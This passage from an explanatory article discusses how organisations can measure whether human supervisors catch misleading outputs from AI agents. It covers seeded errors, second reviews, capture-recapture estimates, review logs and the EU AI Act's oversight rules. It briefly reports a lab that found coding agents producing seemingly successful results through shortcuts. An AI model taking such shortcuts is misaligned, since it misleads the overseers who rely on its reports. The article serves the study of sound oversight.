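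The article reports a survey of 230 US bank professionals in which 34% chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements, the most common answer. But it gives no results from a bank that has tried seeding errors, so the best evidence on how seeding errors would work still comes from airports.

Suppose an agent summarises loan applications, and one applicant earns $4,200 a month. The system changes the income in the summary to $5,200 before showing it to the reviewer. After the reviewer approves or challenges the summary, the system reveals the seeded error, restores the original and asks for a new review. The second review is essential because the original may also contain a real error.

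A seeded error in an agent's work can do more harm than a fake gun, which exists only on the screener's display. Before deciding, the reviewer might mention the $5,200 to a colleague, copy it into another file or phone the applicant about it. The bank can reduce this risk by keeping the altered summary out of its live systems and revealing the error as soon as the reviewer decides. It should also keep a list of seeded errors so it can trace and correct any copies. If someone might act on an output immediately, as with a recommended drug dose, it's safer to use old cases in a separate exercise, even though reviewers will know they are being tested.

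Staff may also feel that their employer is trying to trick them. The bank could tell reviewers in advance that some outputs will contain seeded errors, and agree with them on how it will use the results. Coney suggests anonymous reporting, which makes it harder to use the scores against individuals. That restriction is sensible because it takes many tests to score one person reliably. If 2% of outputs are seeded, a reviewer who checks 50 a day sees one seeded error a day and would need about five months to see 100. The bank could estimate the whole team's challenge rate much sooner.

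Reviewers may learn to look only for the kinds of error the bank seeds, much as the Berlin students guarded only against the kind of failure they had met in training. If every seeded error is a wrong number, reviewers will probably get good at checking numbers but may overlook a missing condition in the contract. The bank should vary the errors and keep adding new ones, and it should design them as fairly as those in an experiment.

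Feedback can mislead people too. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake. Likewise, a reviewer who questions a summary and learns that it wasn't a test might conclude that the summary is correct.

Finally, seeding changes the reviewer behavior it is meant to measure. If 0.1% of an agent's outputs are misleading and the bank adds errors to another 2%, reviewers see errors about 21 times as often as before. Airports use fake threats partly so that screeners see threats more often. But the measured challenge rate then applies to a workplace that seeds errors, and it could fall if the seeding stopped.

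### Having a second person check

An organisation can instead look for real errors by having a second reviewer recheck a random sample of approved outputs. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs in a month. Supervisors challenge 150, of which 60 turn out to be misleading, and approve the other 9,850. The second reviewer rechecks 500 of the approved outputs and finds that ten, or 2%, are misleading. If 2% of all approved outputs are misleading, supervisors missed about 197, and their challenge rate was 60 / (60 + 197), or about 23%.

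This estimate is rough. With ten errors in a sample of 500, the 95% interval for the number of missed errors runs from about 95 to 360, which gives a challenge rate of 14% to 39%. The estimated challenge rate is also likely to be too high, because the second reviewer will miss some errors too.

#### Estimating the errors that both reviewers missed

Ecologists have a method for counting animals they can't all catch, and it also works for errors. Two reviewers independently check the same outputs. If the first finds n1 errors, the second finds n2, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

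N = (n1 × n2) / m

Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors in 1,000 outputs, the second finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The estimated total is (30 × 24) / 18 = 40. The first reviewer found 18 of the 24 errors that the second found, or 75%. If the first reviewer also found 75% of all the errors, then 30 is three-quarters of the total. The two reviewers found 36 different errors between them, which leaves about four that both missed.

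For this to work, the second reviewer must check a sample of all the outputs, including those the first reviewer challenged, without knowing the first reviewer's verdicts. If the second reviewer sees only approved outputs, the two reviewers can't find any of the same errors, so m is zero. Someone also has to confirm that the errors are real, because the two reviewers' false alarms rarely match and therefore inflate the estimate.

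The formula assumes that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder than average for the second to catch. In practice, both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. For example, out of 100 errors, each reviewer might independently catch 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones.

| | Actual errors | First reviewer finds | Second reviewer finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
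| Hard | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 |

The formula gives (50 × 50) / 34, or about 74 errors, when there are 100. Each reviewer appears to have caught 68% of the errors but actually caught half. If someone could sort the errors by difficulty, applying the formula separately to the easy and hard ones would correctly give 50 of each. But sorting doesn't help with errors that neither reviewer could detect. If the earlier example had contained 20 more of those, the reviewers would have found the same errors, and the estimate would still be 40 when the true total was 60.

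Giving the second reviewer different evidence can make shared mistakes less likely. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model analyse the full records of 95 failed agent runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. A second reviewer who, like the first, reads only the agent's final report may never see that evidence.

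Thorough checking takes a lot of time. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, after which a person spends 11 hours verifying them. Few organisations could do that twice for every loan, but they could do it for a small random sample.

### What logs can and cannot show

Logs of approvals, rejections and review times cost almost nothing to collect, but they are easy to misread. If misleading outputs are rare, a 97% approval rate, like that of Claude Code's users, is consistent with almost any rate of challenging them. Supervisors may also override few outputs for reasons unrelated to attention.

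Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned this because they feared scrutiny from above, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically sent debt notices to people who had received welfare payments, many employees processed the notices without proper review. Their performance targets rewarded the number of notices processed rather than accuracy. In both cases, low override rates would reflect management more than people's ability to spot errors.

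People can also notice a problem and let it through. The EDPS describes field experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Very short review times are more informative than long ones. Reading a 1,200-word report takes about five minutes at a normal pace, so someone who approves it after 20 seconds can't have read all of it. A reviewer who takes ten minutes may have read it carefully or may have been doing something else. If the average review time falls over three months, reviewers may be getting careless, or they may have learned where this agent tends to go wrong. Giving them equally difficult seeded errors at the start and end of that period would help distinguish these explanations.

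Approving 40 outputs with one click shows that the reviewer didn't consider each one at that moment, but they may review them individually in another program, before or after approving them. Developers often work this way. A developer might accept all of an agent's edits at once, then read every changed line before adding the code to the main project. The agent's log would show only the bulk approval.

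Logs of one kind of supervision are also a poor guide to another, as the survey by Wu and colleagues suggested. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that evaluates coding agents on scientific tasks. The team examines the agents' outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching them continuously, and has found seemingly successful results that came from shortcuts or misaligned data. A measure of how long people spent watching the agents would miss nearly all of this work.

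The most useful logs record which evidence the supervisor opened before deciding, as the Berlin experiments did. If a loan reviewer approves a summary without opening the applicant's payslips, the bank knows that the reviewer didn't check the income against them.

#### Recruiters who knew how good their AI was

Review times are much more informative when researchers also know which decisions were right. In a field experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with an AI that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, and they knew which they had.

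According to the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, recruiters using a 75% accurate AI did better than those using an 85% accurate one. Those with the less accurate AI spent more time on each application and were less likely to automatically select the AI's preferred candidate. Dell'Acqua describes the risk with better AI as "falling asleep at the wheel".

The reviewers' reduced effort evidently lowered the quality of decisions by more than the AI's extra ten points of accuracy raised it. Review times alone could not have established that. Checking a better AI less is still reasonable in itself, and the time saved may have had some value. Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend using worse AI, and an employer could instead design the work to keep people engaged, for example by having the AI signal when a case is borderline.

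### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, but not most coding agents. Providers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely.

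Article 14 doesn't require a particular challenge rate, or require anyone to measure how often supervisors challenge outputs. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. This resembles a second review, but the article doesn't require anyone to calculate how often the two people disagree.

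These rules don't apply yet because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026).

Lawyers disagree about how much the wording demands. A provider could read it as requiring only a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that it should require measures that make the bias less likely, because the article says oversight must be effective. They acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce, because a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, and some questions, such as whether a hiring decision was fair, may have no agreed right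 answer. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could look for signs of inattention in the timing of people's decisions. They also warn that providers might respond by encouraging people to reject too many good outputs.

Regulators could use a checklist to assess compliance with human oversight requirements, asking, for example, whether overseers are trained and whether there is a stop button. A company could pass such a check even if its overseers missed every error. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with tests of whether overseers detect and correct errors. Such tests provide much better evidence, but they take expertise and money, and the results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer et al. suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running a test when the checklist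 leaves doubts.

Technical standards may eventually go further than the law. A draft European standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias". DIN, Germany's standards body, published it in August and took public comments until October. If the EU adopts the final version as a harmonised standard, regulators will presume that systems that conform to it meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

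### Who is responsible for a low rate

Supervisors may not be to blame for a low challenge rate. Passi and Singh argue that companies treat users as the safety mechanism for AI agents without giving them the authority or resources to do the job. Users then risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others caused. A pause button, for example, is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent is doing. Passi and Singh want companies that build agents to make the agents' work easier to inspect, and organisations that use them to give supervisors enough time, training and authority.

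This is a good reason not to grade individuals on their challenge rates, but the rates are still worth measuring. An organisation could give randomly chosen reviewers ten minutes per output instead of two, or access to the agent's full record. If those reviewers then challenge many more seeded errors without rejecting more sound outputs, the working conditions were the problem.

A challenge rate also means little without details of how it was measured. Any report of one should disclose:

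- what counted as a challenge, and who decided whether each output was misleading
- where the errors came from (seeded errors, a second review or known incidents), and how many different kinds there were
- how common errors were during the measurement, compared with ordinary work
- the false-challenge rate, measured on sound outputs from the same work
- the numbers behind the percentage and its uncertainty, for example "40 reviewers challenged 312 of 480 seeded errors, or 65%, with an interval of 57% to 73% after allowing for repeated answers from the same people"
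- what supervisors knew about the test, and whether the results affected their pay or jobs
- how much time, evidence and authority they had, and how long they had been working with that version of the agent
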